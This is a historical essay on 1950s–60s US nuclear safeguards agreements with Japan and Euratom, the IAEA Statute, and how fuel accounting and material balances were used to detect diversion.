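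When Japanese negotiators asked the Americans to clarify the purchase option, the State Department cited a November 1956 presidential statement that the United States would use plutonium bought from abroad only for peaceful purposes. Japan presumably wanted to be sure that plutonium from its power stations would not go into American bombs.

The AEC could appoint inspectors after consulting Japan, and either government could ask for Japanese officials to accompany them. The inspectors could go to all places and see all data necessary to account for the safeguarded material, and could make their own measurements. They could therefore check the records against the fuel, take samples and find undeclared uranium, whereas visitors in 1955 could only observe. But they had no general right to search Japan, so they could not inspect a hidden plant that ran entirely on Japanese uranium unless accounting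 for American material led them there. The agreement does not specify how many inspectors could come, how often, or with how much notice. Under a note, the Americans could use the information they gathered only to check that the use was civil.

If Japan broke the safeguards or its guaranties and did not correct the breach "within a reasonable time", the United States could suspend or end the agreement and require the return of materials and equipment. The agreement does not define a reasonable time or provide for a neutral body to decide whether a breach had occurred, so the United States could act on its own judgement, although the governments had agreed to consult on arrangements for any return.

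The right to demand return was a weak remedy on its own. Fresh fuel can be shipped back, but a power reactor that has run for some years is too large and radioactive to return. A government that had diverted plutonium to make a bomb would have little reason to give the rest back. By the IAEA's present estimates, it could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts in weeks, perhaps before a reasonable time had passed. Suspension was a more credible threat because the reactor would stop when its fuel ran out, but this worked only if Japan could not buy enriched uranium elsewhere. The right to demand return was probably most useful as a test, since a refusal would turn a dispute about bookkeeping into an open breach.

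The agreement with Japan does not expressly continue the safeguards beyond its ten-year term. The 1955 agreement with Israel at least required Israel to return the leased fuel when the agreement ended. If Japan bought fuel in the ninth year, that fuel would still be producing plutonium when the agreement ended.

### The IAEA Statute

The AEC staff wrote that the rights in the comprehensive agreements appeared "in almost identical words" in the Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature in October 1956. Article XII of the Statute contains a counterpart to each right in the Japanese agreement, but the texts differ in some important details.

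| Subject | Japanese agreement, 1958 | IAEA Statute, Article XII |
|---|---|---|
| Design | AEC may review | IAEA may examine and approve |
| Reprocessing | In an AEC plant or one acceptable to the AEC | IAEA approves the method, to prevent diversion and protect health |
| Plutonium the state may keep | What its peaceful programme needs | What it needs for research, or for reactors that exist or are under construction |
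| Surplus plutonium | The United States may buy it or require storage | IAEA may require deposit, but must return it promptly on request for permitted uses |
| Inspectors' access | All places and data needed to account for the material | The same "at all times", and also to people who work with the material |
| Escorts | At either government's request | At the state's request, but they may not delay the inspector |
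| Breach | Suspension, termination, return | The same, with a report to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly |

The IAEA had the stronger inspection rights on paper, because Article XII of its Statute gives inspectors access "at all times". AEC staff described access under the bilateral agreements in the same words, but the Japanese text omits them. Japan could have cited the omission to refuse a night visit or insist on notice, although its promise to facilitate the safeguards would have weakened its case. However, the Japanese agreement expressly allows independent measurements, which Article XII only implies through the inspector's duty to account for material.

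The Statute's clause on plutonium was a compromise with India. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), an article in the Michigan Law Review, described the conference that adopted the Statute, where safeguards took up about half the debates. India objected to the IAEA's almost unrestricted right to dispose of the plutonium that states made in their own power reactors, arguing that this would give the agency lasting power over their economies. The United States thought the right essential to stop states stockpiling plutonium. Under the compromise, states could keep what they could use in research or in reactors that they had or were building. Bechhoefer and Stein noted that with the technology of the time this covered very little plutonium, so the IAEA could still claim most of it. The Japanese agreement's test of need is vaguer and, on its face, was easier for a recipient to satisfy.

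The texts were deliberately similar. Bechhoefer and Stein saw this as a step towards uniform safeguards. The newer American agreements also committed both governments to consult about transferring the administration of safeguards to the IAEA. In the Japanese agreement, American rights would lapse to the extent that the two governments replaced them with IAEA safeguards. If the consultation failed, either government could end the agreement, and Japan would then have to return the nuclear material it had received, though the clause does not mention reactors.

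### Broad rights first, techniques later

When the AEC drafted these agreements, it did not yet know how it would inspect a large power reactor. Its staff wanted a right of access broad enough to cover whatever techniques they developed before the first large reactors started up. They also believed that rights had some effect even when nobody fully used them, as long as there were active inspectors who could.

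The AEC may also have had a bargaining reason, though its staff paper does not give one. A country that wants its first power reactor has a strong incentive to accept conditions. Once the reactor is supplying electricity, the country can resist new conditions, and the supplier would have to threaten a power cut to get them.

The disadvantage was that governments reopened the question of how inspectors would use these rights. The IAEA Statute already gave access at all times, but member states wanted a detailed definition of what inspectors would do. The United States concluded that the members would not approve a complete system, so it proposed one in stages, beginning with reactors under 100 megawatts of heat. The hardest argument was over how often to inspect. The members settled on an American formula that limited routine inspections to a number that rose with a reactor's capacity to produce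 plutonium, up to six a year at 100 megawatts. It assumed that inspectors should be able to detect the diversion of 200 grams of fissionable material between visits.

The formula was reasonable for its purpose, since 200 grams is a fortieth of a significant quantity of plutonium. The example shows, however, that a broad right did not determine how much inspection a state would accept. The AEC's strategy still worked in one important respect, because the access right already in the Statute allowed the members to agree in principle in 1964 that inspectors could live at large plants and arrive without notice.

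### Which supplies should bring safeguards

The United States also had to decide which exports should carry these conditions. The AEC staff called an item that required safeguards a "trigger". Fuel and complete reactors were obvious triggers. But a reactor also contains copper wire, nuts and bolts, concrete and steel, and no supplier could demand inspection of a power station for selling such ordinary materials. The threshold had to fall somewhere between these materials and a complete reactor, at the point where a sale was important enough to justify safeguards.

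The Japanese agreement names uranium, thorium, plutonium, moderator material and reactors as triggers for safeguards. The AEC did not need Japan's consent to add other materials, or other equipment that it would supply only under safeguards, although Japan could decline to buy such equipment. This flexibility was useful in a new industry where nobody knew which components would matter.

The United States and Japan were to exchange unclassified information on the design and operation of power reactors, but sharing information did not trigger safeguards. A Japanese company could have built a reactor from American drawings and loaded it with Japanese uranium and moderator without being subject to US inspection. Some countries were already learning to build their own reactors. By mid-1958 Argentina had built an Argonaut, a small type of training reactor, with fuel elements it had made itself,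 and was considering exporting the design for less than $100,000. An Argonaut still needed enriched uranium, which would trigger safeguards if it came from the United States, but a natural-uranium reactor would not need it.

In May 1958 the AEC allowed American mining companies to sell natural uranium abroad themselves. Without adequate safeguards, a country could buy no more than 1,000 kilograms in total, and a single customer no more than 100. The country limit was cautious, because a tonne of natural uranium could not yield a significant quantity of plutonium. It contains about 7 kilograms of U-235, and a reactor burning it makes somewhat less than one atom of plutonium for each U-235 atom it uses up. But the limit counted only American sales, and a country could also buy from other suppliers.

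The IAEA's system had a similar list, covering nuclear material above certain amounts, reactors or substantial parts of them, and several specialised materials. Its Board of Governors was to judge components case by case. The intensity of safeguards depended on the nature and output of the project, whichever item triggered them, so a country that imported only the moderator for a large reactor would face the same inspections as one that imported everything. This is technically sound, because the plutonium is equally dangerous either way, but it also gives a buyer a strong reason to get the triggering item from a supplier that requires weaker safeguards.

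The AEC staff considered competition of this kind "a major threat to the system". Bechhoefer and Stein had made the same point in 1957, arguing that the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union could defeat one of the main purposes of the IAEA by supplying material on easier terms than the Statute's. Experts had already met in Geneva in August 1955 to discuss uniform safeguards. Matching the American agreements to the Statute offered a common minimum, but other suppliers had to choose to adopt it.

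Britain was the United States' main competitor in Japan. Japan signed an agreement with Britain (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, *Agreement for Co-operation in the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy*, 1959) on the same day as its American one. It intended to buy a 150-megawatt British reactor of the Calder Hall type, which runs on natural uranium. American safeguards would not apply to the reactor unless it used American material or equipment. The AEC knew that such reactors had a particular appeal, because some countries might not want to depend on enriched uranium that only the United States could supply.

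Competition from Britain gave Japan another set of terms to compare with the American ones, although Britain did not ask for less. The United States was also making its own terms less uniform by negotiating, in the same months, an arrangement under which Euratom would inspect itself. The AEC and the State Department expected that other recipients might object.

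## The 1958 agreement with Euratom: a region that inspected itself

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, began on 1 January 1958, together with the Common Market. Its six members were France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Within a few months it was negotiating with the United States over reactors of American design, which were to give its members about a million kilowatts of electrical capacity by 1963. The two sides signed Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) in Brussels on 8 November. The United States offered a loan of up to $135 million, and the AEC undertook to sell up to 30,000 kilograms of U-235, which is eleven times Japan's ceiling, or 400 significant quantities of low-enriched uranium. Japan had accepted American inspectors five months earlier, but in Europe, Euratom's own inspectors would check the American material.

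### Why Washington agreed

The six governments wanted electricity quickly. In *Nuclear Safeguards*, Fischer (2007), a diplomat who had helped draft the IAEA's Statute, recalls that West European leaders expected nuclear power to free them from dependence on Arab oil and to drive European unity. They needed American fuel and technology to start, and Fischer says they gave Euratom a safeguards system because the United States would not have supplied them without one.

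The Europeans also wanted to be treated as equals. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, defended the arrangement to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*, dated 23 May 1958. He wrote that after two months of talks he believed Euratom would break off negotiations if the United States insisted on its own inspection rights. He argued that the new Community needed "a status of equality" and so could not accept outside inspectors until the major powers did, and nobody was inspecting American, British or Soviet plants at the time.

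France had further reasons. It was working towards a bomb, which it tested in February 1960, and it had reportedly started a pilot plant for enriching uranium in December 1957. The Euratom treaty did not rule this out. Fischer notes that Euratom's is the only safeguards charter that does not forbid diverting safeguarded material to weapons. Its inspectors check that users put nuclear material to its declared use, and material that a member sets aside for defence is exempt. France also did not want Euratom to control its foreign dealings. By 1960 it was claiming the right to make its own nuclear agreements with other countries, in a dispute over fuel for the experimental reactor Rapsodie. Ozga (2001) finds the same pattern in the Baruch Plan talks and in later regional schemes, where governments dropped controls they thought desirable in order to protect their economic and political sovereignty.

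Dulles and Eisenhower accepted these terms mainly because they wanted a united Western Europe. Dulles treated France's political crisis as a reason to hurry. The French government had fallen in April, its successor was under attack over Algeria, and he thought this showed how much France needed a larger European framework. In the progress report that Lay circulated, the State Department and the AEC gave the National Security Council a similar justification, citing the six countries' ties to the United States through NATO and America's traditional support for European institutions. Eisenhower approved the programme on 17 June.

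State Department officials gave another reason in the June 1960 *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written while they were preparing for a congressional hearing. They said America's own safeguards had "very little validity in fact" because the country was unable or unwilling to police them adequately. If so, the United States had given up very little. The officials were defending a deal their department had promoted, but the paper was internal, and they had no obvious reason to belittle American inspection to one another. Their argument is weaker for later years. Few large reactors existed abroad in 1958, but more would start up, and the AEC would have no right to inspect those in Europe.

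### From the treaty's controls to the signed principles

According to the archive's summary, the April 1958 *Note on Control by the Joint US-Euratom Working Party* (Wilson Center, 1958) describes controls under the Euratom treaty that would keep nuclear material from being diverted from its intended purposes. These controls alone could not satisfy American law, because Section 123 required a guaranty against any military use, and a user who declared a military purpose and kept to it would have complied with them.

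The two sides closed this gap in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Joint Nuclear Power Program* (Department of State Bulletin, 1958), which they signed in Brussels on 29 May and in Washington on 12 June. Euratom guaranteed that it would not put American material and equipment, or anything produced with them, to military use. It also agreed not to let American supplies leave the Community without American consent, and to maintain a "mutually satisfactory" safeguards system. The peaceful-use promise applied in every member state, so a French weapons programme could not lawfully use American uranium or plutonium made from it.

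An attachment set out the principles of the system, and the November agreement repeated them as Annex B. The Euratom Commission, the Community's executive, would:

- examine and approve the design of any plant that used American equipment or material, or material derived from them;
- require operating records and progress reports;
- require plutonium and enriched uranium that nobody was currently using to be stored in Euratom facilities under safeguards;
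- set up an inspectorate with access "at all times" to the places, data and people it needed, and with the power to make its own measurements.

On paper these powers were stronger than the AEC's in Japan, because they included approving designs. The drafters took them largely from the IAEA's Statute but gave all of them to the Euratom Commission.

Congress approved the underlying international agreement on 20 August 1958, and Eisenhower signed the Euratom Cooperation Act eight days later. The cooperation agreement then went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in January 1959 for its thirty-day wait. The record of the committee's hearings, *Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959), includes the AEC's list of what had changed since June 1958.

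Two reactors could now start as late as 1965, and the description of eligible reactor types no longer included the word "proven", so that newer designs could qualify. The loan needed adequate security, and Euratom would have to return any enriched uranium it failed to pay for. The AEC's reprocessing service would be available to Euratom only to the extent that it was available to American companies. The United States limited its commitment to buy European plutonium to ten years of each reactor's operation. The new Act capped the total at 4,100 kilograms, more than 500 significant quantities, and restricted the plutonium to peaceful use.

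None of the changes affected the safeguards articles. The State Department recalled in 1960 that the committee had raised no questions about them during its long review of the programme. Congress had therefore secured a right to recover uranium that Europe did not pay for, but the agreement gave no such right over uranium that Europe diverted.

### What the United States kept

The differences from the Japanese agreement show how much the United States conceded.

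| Subject | Japan, June 1958 | Euratom, November 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Appointed by the AEC | Appointed by Euratom |
| American checks | Direct access and measurements | Visits and consultation, plus verification by agreed methods |
| Reprocessing plant | The AEC's own or one it accepts | The AEC's own or "other facilities" |
| Surplus plutonium | United States may buy first | IAEA may buy first, then the United States offers to buy |
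| Idle plutonium | Stored where the AEC designates | Stored in Euratom facilities |
| Safeguards failure | Suspension, termination, return | End of the cooperation |

The right to verify was the most important thing the United States kept. The signed agreement provides only for "frequent consultations and exchanges of visits", to assure each side that Euratom's system worked and that the two sides' accounting standards stayed reasonably comparable. An exchange of letters, described in the report that Lay circulated, used stronger language. In it, the United States and Euratom recognised that the memorandum provided for verification "by mutually approved scientific methods" of the effectiveness of the safeguards on American material and on any fissionable material derived from it.

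The United States could check whether Euratom's system worked, but only by methods that Euratom had approved. With that approval, Americans might test Euratom's instruments, for example, or compare its samples with their own. They had no right to choose a reactor in Italy and go there to count its fuel. The letters made no provision for Euratom rejecting every method the Americans proposed. In 1960 the State Department described the arrangement as a right to verify the system's operations and be satisfied that they were proper, which somewhat overstated American powers. Its briefing gave no example of the United States using the right.

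The main sanction was to end the programme. Article XII made continued cooperation depend on an effective system that followed Annex B, so the United States could stop supplying fuel if it lost confidence in it. This threat was serious for as long as Euratom's reactors needed American enriched uranium, which they would for years. But the United States could not lawfully demand the return of fuel that Europe had already received and paid for.

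An individual recipient needed American consent to send supplied uranium to a neighbour, but Euratom needed it only when material left the Community. Uranium could therefore pass from Belgium to France without American approval. Euratom kept legal title to all the enriched uranium and distributed it to users in the six countries.

American agreements with individual member states continued alongside the new one until the parties agreed to change them. Under the Euratom treaty, the Community was meant to take them over. The United States was willing to negotiate the transfer, but France resisted, and the two systems overlapped for some time.

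### Cole's objection and Euratom's defenders

Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, was an American who had chaired the Joint Committee when Congress wrote the 1954 law. He wanted the IAEA to safeguard the material going to Euratom, and wrote to Strauss on 12 May 1958 and to Eisenhower three days later. *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960, Western European Integration and Security* lists the letter to Eisenhower as personal and confidential. Cole argued that self-inspection undermined the Agency's central task and set a precedent that other regions would copy, and he warned of demands for a "Latinatom".

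The timing made his first point strong. The IAEA had existed for less than a year and had not yet inspected anything. The United States, its founder, was about to sign its largest supply agreement so far, with a group of countries that included West Germany, whose nuclear industry worried the Soviet Union most. If the IAEA did not inspect there, it would be left to inspect mostly weaker countries, which would soon notice the unequal treatment.

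Others shared his concern. On 8 June the New York Times reported that the AEC had objections to the agreement. The next day Bernard Baruch, who had proposed international ownership of nuclear plants in 1946, wrote to Eisenhower asking for reassurance that Euratom would not inspect itself. Robert McKinney, who had represented the United States at the IAEA, came to think that American support for Euratom had undermined the Agency.

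Dulles answered that IAEA inspection was politically impossible. The six countries were America's principal allies on the continent, and they feared that IAEA teams would include Soviet and East European inspectors who could study a crucial part of their economies. These fears explain why the six would have refused IAEA inspection, but they are not evidence that Euratom's own inspections would be effective.

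The better defence of Euratom's self-inspection was that it differed from a national authority checking its own plants. Euratom's inspectors worked for a Commission that no single government controlled, so a German plant could not rely on German officials to overlook a loss. The Community owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil plants. Under its treaty, it could punish an operator with a warning, loss of financial or technical help, temporary outside management, or withdrawal of the material. The IAEA had no comparable power inside a member state.

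These sanctions were best suited to dishonest companies. If a government cheated, the Euratom Commission's main recourse was the Community's Court of Justice. The five other members would have had good reason to watch West Germany closely, which was a safeguard. But governments outside the Community lacked the members' access and had to take Euratom's word that nothing was missing. The United States trusted its allies and could tolerate this, but the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept it.

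Cole did obtain some concessions. Euratom agreed to give the IAEA the first option on surplus plutonium and to consult it with the aim of making the two safeguards systems "reasonably compatible". Euratom also told the United States that the two of them would consult about letting the IAEA take over if the Agency established an international system. Kratzer, in *IAEA Safeguards*, describes language added to the agreement before its adoption as hortatory, encouraging cooperation without requiring it. The plutonium option had little value either. In mid-1958 the IAEA's board was cutting its proposed budget for the next year from $12 million to about $7 million, so the Agency could hardly have bought much plutonium at the full American price.

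### What followed

The joint programme was much smaller than planned. Energy shortages eased, and the first invitation for reactor proposals produced only one firm project, SENN in Italy. The United States had accepted Euratom's safeguards for the joint programme, but in June 1960 the two sides signed an additional agreement to supply material outside it, mostly for Italy's national projects, which Euratom's inspectors would also check.

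Cole's prediction that other regions would copy Euratom's arrangement was mostly wrong. Argentina and Brazil did set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, but it works alongside the IAEA, and each body can verify compliance independently. The Euratom precedent had more effect on Japan, which obtained an agreement in the 1970s that fitted IAEA safeguards to its national system. Fischer treats this as one of the steps that allowed Japan to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

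Cole was closer to the truth about the damage to the IAEA. Some leading Euratom countries saw the IAEA's safeguards as a threat to Euratom, and Fischer recalls that many West European governments accepted the Agency's first safeguards system only reluctantly in 1961. The Soviet bloc and India also resisted it, so Euratom was one of several causes of the damage. The promised consultation about an IAEA takeover of safeguards did not lead to a takeover, although the IAEA could safeguard almost every type of plant by 1968.

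The arrangement caused a larger problem in the NPT negotiations, which Bunn (2006), one of the American negotiators, recounts in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. The United States needed an inspection clause that both the Soviet Union and American allies could accept. Its draft of August 1965 referred to "International Atomic Energy Agency or equivalent international safeguards", and the words "or equivalent" left room for Euratom. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state. West Germany and Italy refused inspectors who might be Soviet nationals. The next American draft, in 1966, omitted inspection.

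The deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed a compromise in which Euratom's inspectors would be like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA would be like the outside auditor who periodically checks their work. The idea at first persuaded neither West Germany nor Italy. Then Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation suggested that states might accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording would let Euratom's members negotiate as a group without the treaty having to name Euratom.

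Neither delegation had authority to agree to this. Bunn and his Soviet counterparts wrote a text anyway, and each side reported it to its capital as the other's draft. After further changes, the two governments presented the article to the Geneva disarmament conference on 18 January 1968.

Euratom's members, except France, signed the NPT in 1968 and 1969 but delayed ratifying it until the IAEA had written safeguards rules they could accept, which gave them considerable influence over the rules. The United States had some influence too, because once the NPT was in force, Washington could not lawfully keep supplying fuel for Belgian, Italian and West German reactors unless those countries accepted IAEA safeguards. In 1973 the IAEA, Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons agreed to combine their inspections, and these members ratified the NPT in 1975.

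The settlement gave each side of the 1958 dispute part of what it had wanted. Euratom kept its inspectorate, and the IAEA gained access to the plants fifteen years after Cole had asked for it. The IAEA's role as auditor resembled the check on Euratom's system that the United States had obtained in 1958, except that the IAEA's own inspectors visited the plants. Dulles had a point about timing, since the six would almost certainly have refused this arrangement in 1958. But the delay let Euratom become an established institution with a monopoly on inspection to defend, and ending that monopoly took a new treaty and the prospect of losing American fuel.

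Running two inspectorates in the same plants also duplicated effort. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom secretariats agreed on a "new partnership approach", which, according to Fischer, cut IAEA inspections in Euratom's non-nuclear-weapon states by nearly 25 percent. France and Britain, the latter a member of the Community from 1973 to 2020, had separate agreements with the IAEA, according to NTI. In those two countries Euratom's safeguards covered only civilian nuclear activities.

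## Fuel records, reports and the material balance

In Europe, the Euratom Commission collected the records of American fuel. In most other recipient countries, the AEC collected them until the IAEA took over, and an inspection began with paperwork in the United States. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed the AEC staff paper on the reasoning behind safeguards and a companion paper from July 1965 that describes a typical inspection.

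### The AEC's ledger and the recipient's reports

The AEC recorded the quantity and type of nuclear material in each shipment to each country. The recipient kept its own records and sent the AEC periodic material balance reports, which gave the location of the material and listed what the country had consumed or lost. Before an inspection, AEC staff compared these reports with their own ledger and noted every difference for the inspectors to resolve. If the country had a central records office, the inspectors went there first and repeated the comparison. They then compared both sets of figures with the books of each reactor, fuel plant or laboratory before counting or measuring any fuel.

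These comparisons would catch a shipment entered twice, a fuel element that one office had forgotten, or a government that diverted fuel and did nothing to hide it. To hide a diversion, a government would need an entry that explained the missing material. The easiest was a processing loss, which takes uranium off the books without anyone having to present it later. Plants that make or reprocess fuel always lose some material as dust in filters, residue in pipes and traces in waste water.

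The AEC therefore paid particular attention to losses. Its staff read the country's explanation for each one and compared the amount with earlier losses in similar processes. If a loss looked too large, the inspectors investigated it on their visit. The AEC expected the country to report unusual losses immediately and could schedule a special inspection.

The AEC's ledger was also weak at its first entry, the quantity shipped. In November 1965 an AEC team examined the books of the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a company in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that made reactor fuel. NUMEC had sent about 8.8 tonnes of uranium abroad since 1957, most of it low-enriched. The AEC's Division of Nuclear Materials Management reported in *Control Over Enriched Uranium* (1966) that the AEC did not independently confirm the quantity in any shipment, foreign or domestic. AEC offices checked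 that the documents agreed and carried the right signatures, but the AEC relied on the shipper's internal controls and the receiver's measurements for the quantities. The division thought NUMEC's controls were good enough unless there was "a deliberate collusion", and it was studying whether the AEC should check shipments physically.

The risk was probably modest. A foreign laboratory had good reason to complain if a shipment was short, because it would later have to account for every gram on the document. But the AEC judged a recipient's reports against a private company's figure. The American records also had gaps much later. In 1982 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, found the central system for tracking exported highly enriched uranium "incomplete and inaccurate" (*Obstacles To U.S. Ability To Control And Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad*), and GAO's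 *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) still described a limited ability to account for American material overseas.

### The balance at a research reactor

A material balance compares what a site should hold with what someone finds there. The IAEA writes it as an equation:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is everything that was added, Y is everything that was removed or used up, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there according to the records. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". A positive MUF means material is missing, and a negative one means the site has more than its records show. The 1965 papers do not print the equation, but the AEC was making the same comparison.

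A hypothetical 5-megawatt research reactor, the size of Israel's at Nahal Soreq, starts with no fuel and receives elements containing 6 kilograms of U-235, so PB is 0 and X is 6. It then runs for the equivalent of 100 days at full power, or 500 megawatt-days. If it consumes 1.25 grams of U-235 per megawatt-day, Y is 500 × 1.25 = 625 grams, or 0.625 kilograms. About 1.05 of those 1.25 grams split, and the rest absorbs neutrons without splitting and becomes U-236. The book inventory is 6 − 0.625 = 5.375 kilograms, so the fuel should contain about 0.6 kilograms less U-235 when the operator returns it than when it arrived.

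If chemists find 5.375 kilograms in the returned fuel, MUF is zero. If they find only 4.75 kilograms, MUF is 0.625 kilograms. The operator may have taken the missing material, or the reactor may have burned it by running for 200 days while the logbook recorded 100.

An operator could therefore try to hide a theft by overstating how long the reactor had run, but this would be hard to do well. If each element held 200 grams, he would have to remove about three of them, and anyone who counted the returned elements would see that they were missing. To keep the count right, he would have to put in dummies or open and rebuild real elements. The chemists would also find too little U-236, since 200 days of running should leave about 200 grams and 100 days only about 100.

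The AEC staff called the analysis of the used fuel a final and effective check on diversion. The check was strong because the fuel had by then left the recipient's possession and gone to a plant in the United States or a safeguarded plant elsewhere. Small errors in the power record mattered little. A 5 percent error would change the expected consumption in the example by about 31 grams, a tiny fraction of a significant quantity.

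The disadvantage was that chemists could analyze the fuel only after it had cooled and travelled to the plant, far too late to stop a government that had taken unused fuel enriched to 90 percent. The analysis also could not reveal whether a government had irradiated undeclared uranium, because the American fuel would still come back with about the expected amount of U-235. This mattered little at a small research reactor, where the plutonium produced this way would be negligible.

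For power reactors, the AEC staff reduced the problem to making sure that everything irradiated in the reactor, whatever its origin, went to a controlled reprocessing plant. Because inspectors could not be certain of this, the staff also wanted operating records, so that they could estimate from the reactor's power output how much plutonium it should have made. These estimates were rough because power does not convert precisely into plutonium and the operator controlled the instruments that measured the power.

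### The balance at a plutonium plant

A reactor holds its material in fuel elements that an inspector can count. The IAEA calls such a place an item facility and expects its material unaccounted for (MUF) to be exactly zero, so any other result is a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. A reprocessing plant dissolves the elements and handles plutonium as liquid and powder. Its operators can measure the plutonium only by weighing, sampling and analysing it, and each step adds some error, so MUF at such a plant is almost never zero, even if everybody is honest.

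Suppose a plant reprocesses the 400 kilograms of plutonium that four reactors of Yankee's size produce in a year. It begins the year with 20 kilograms in its tanks, receives the 400, ships out 395 and finds 25 at the end. MUF is (20 + 400 − 395) − 25 = 0. Suppose also that the measurements have a combined error of 2 percent of the 400 kilograms, the lower end of the 2 to 3 percent range in the American arms control studies. The uncertainty is 0.02 × 400 = 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. Enough plutonium for a bomb could therefore be missing even when MUF is zero, and measurement error alone could produce a MUF of 8 kilograms.

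If 8 kilograms is the standard deviation, about two in three results from an honest plant would fall within 8 kilograms of zero, and the plant would report a loss of more than 8 kilograms about one year in six. To have no more than one false alarm in twenty years, inspectors would have to ignore any loss below about 13 kilograms. They would then detect the removal of 8 kilograms only about one time in four. They would have a 95 percent chance of detection only if about 26 kilograms, more than three significant quantities, were missing.

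Better measurement helps, but the uncertainty grows with the amount of plutonium a plant processes. The IAEA now expects an error of 1 percent when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance, a figure that dates from operating experience in the 1970s. For 400 kilograms of plutonium, the uncertainty is 4 kilograms, and a loss would still have to reach about 13 kilograms before inspectors would almost certainly detect it. Closing the balance more often would also help, since less plutonium is processed in each period, but the operator may have to stop work and clean out the equipment to take a good inventory.

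The same difficulty arose with uranium at NUMEC's plant. Figures from the Division of Nuclear Materials Management give a material balance for the plant's first eight years.

| Uranium at NUMEC's Apollo plant, 1957 to October 1965 | U-235 (kg) |
|---|---|
| Received | 14,693 |
| Shipped | 13,993 |
| Found on site | 522 |
| Total loss | 178 |
| Loss the team could explain | 84 |
| Unaccounted for | 94 |

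Of the 84 kilograms that the team could explain, 58 had gone out in waste water and 16 up the exhaust stacks, and the team allowed 5 for uranium carried out on shoes and laundry. The 94 kilograms it could not explain was only 0.64 percent of what the plant had received. That would have been a good result by the standard of the arms control studies, but if the uranium was all highly enriched, it was nearly four significant quantities.

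The team found no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out. It found many ordinary reasons for a poor balance. The company had 731 used air filters in storage, but its inventory omitted 704 of them. The team estimated that all 731 contained about 6.5 kilograms of U-235. NUMEC may have discarded up to 15 kilograms more in waste water than the team estimated, because it took its samples at a poor point in the tank. The company generally recorded a loss only when a contract ended, using the amount its engineers had guessed when they bid for the work. Supervisors had destroyed many production records, apparently by accident, in a clean-up during a strike in early 1964.

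Scrap losses at NUMEC, an American company, weaken the AEC's plan to judge a foreign plant's losses by past experience. When NUMEC recovered uranium from scrap, it mixed the scrap of several customers and assumed a loss of about 1.5 percent. It later kept two large batches separate and lost 6.1 percent of one and about 3 percent of the other. If a foreign government had diverted 1 or 2 percent of its uranium and declared it as scrap loss, the declared loss would have been within the range that NUMEC reported.

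### Records on both sides of a border

The AEC staff considered some records better evidence than others. They believed that record-keeping could be an effective control in itself when material moved between plants in different countries. The sender and the receiver each write down a quantity, so two governments hold records of the transfer, and neither can change the other's.

An American company might make fuel for a Danish reactor, which later sends the used fuel to a British plant. If Denmark kept back some of the uranium, the British analysis would show less than the American and Danish records implied. Denmark could hide the gap only by persuading Britain to falsify its measurements too. The IAEA calls this kind of disagreement a shipper/receiver difference. If a sender declares 100 kilograms in a drum and the receiver measures 95, the difference is 5 kilograms.

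An honest shipper and receiver can report very different amounts of uranium for the same shipment. *A Case Study of a Shipper-Receiver Difference Investigation* (Jones, 1966) describes scrap that an American fuel maker sent to another firm for recovery. The two firms' uranium figures differed by about 15 percent, an amount large enough to matter for safeguards. Scrap is especially hard to measure, so a difference of this size in finished fuel elements would be much more suspicious. A shipper/receiver difference is useful mainly because it shows inspectors where to look, and because they can find it without anyone admitting wrongdoing.

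Inspectors can also compare a reactor's reports with the output of a reprocessing plant. The United States had put its Yankee reactor under IAEA inspection and was sending the Agency regular accounting and operating reports. *International Inspections in the U. S.* (Downing, 1968) says that ten IAEA inspectors stayed at the private reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, in August and September 1967, while it processed Yankee's fuel. They could compare the plutonium that came out with the amount they expected from the reactor's reports. The inspectors had to be there because both plants were in the same country.

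According to the AEC staff, records lose most of their value as a control if a single state holds the material throughout, because a government that diverted material would presumably have to falsify them. The inspector's three-way comparison would then be less useful than it seemed. The central office's figures would match the reactor's because the same government had written both, and only the AEC's ledger would be independent. That ledger recorded what had crossed the American border, but it had no independent figure for plutonium made in the recipient's reactors or uranium the recipient had mined itself.

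False records are still difficult to keep. Current IAEA rules require a facility to keep accounting records, which track its nuclear material, and operating records, which for a reactor include the power produced and the position of each fuel element. Both are supported by shipping papers, laboratory results and instrument charts. Inspectors check these documents against each other, so a government that invents a loss must alter several kinds of document consistently for years. This is a burden for a small laboratory with a few staff who dislike the task, but a national programme that plans the deception from the beginning would find it much easier.

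Fuel was easier to account for in countries without their own fuel plants, because it arrived from abroad as finished elements and often went back in the same form. The AEC could measure it after its return. By 1965 most of the AEC's inspections had been of research reactors and the plants that made their fuel. The AEC inspected countries with reprocessing plants more often.

Euratom was between the two cases. Uranium that went from Belgium to France crossed a national border, and the two operators kept separate books, but both reported to the same Commission.

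### A thief or a government

The AEC had developed its domestic accounting to catch thieves. For example, the division advised NUMEC to keep a general ledger, number its containers, fill in a form whenever material moved between areas of the plant, take a full inventory at least once a year, and tell its managers about losses. An employee who stole uranium would then leave a gap between one area's records and the next, and his managers would want to find it.

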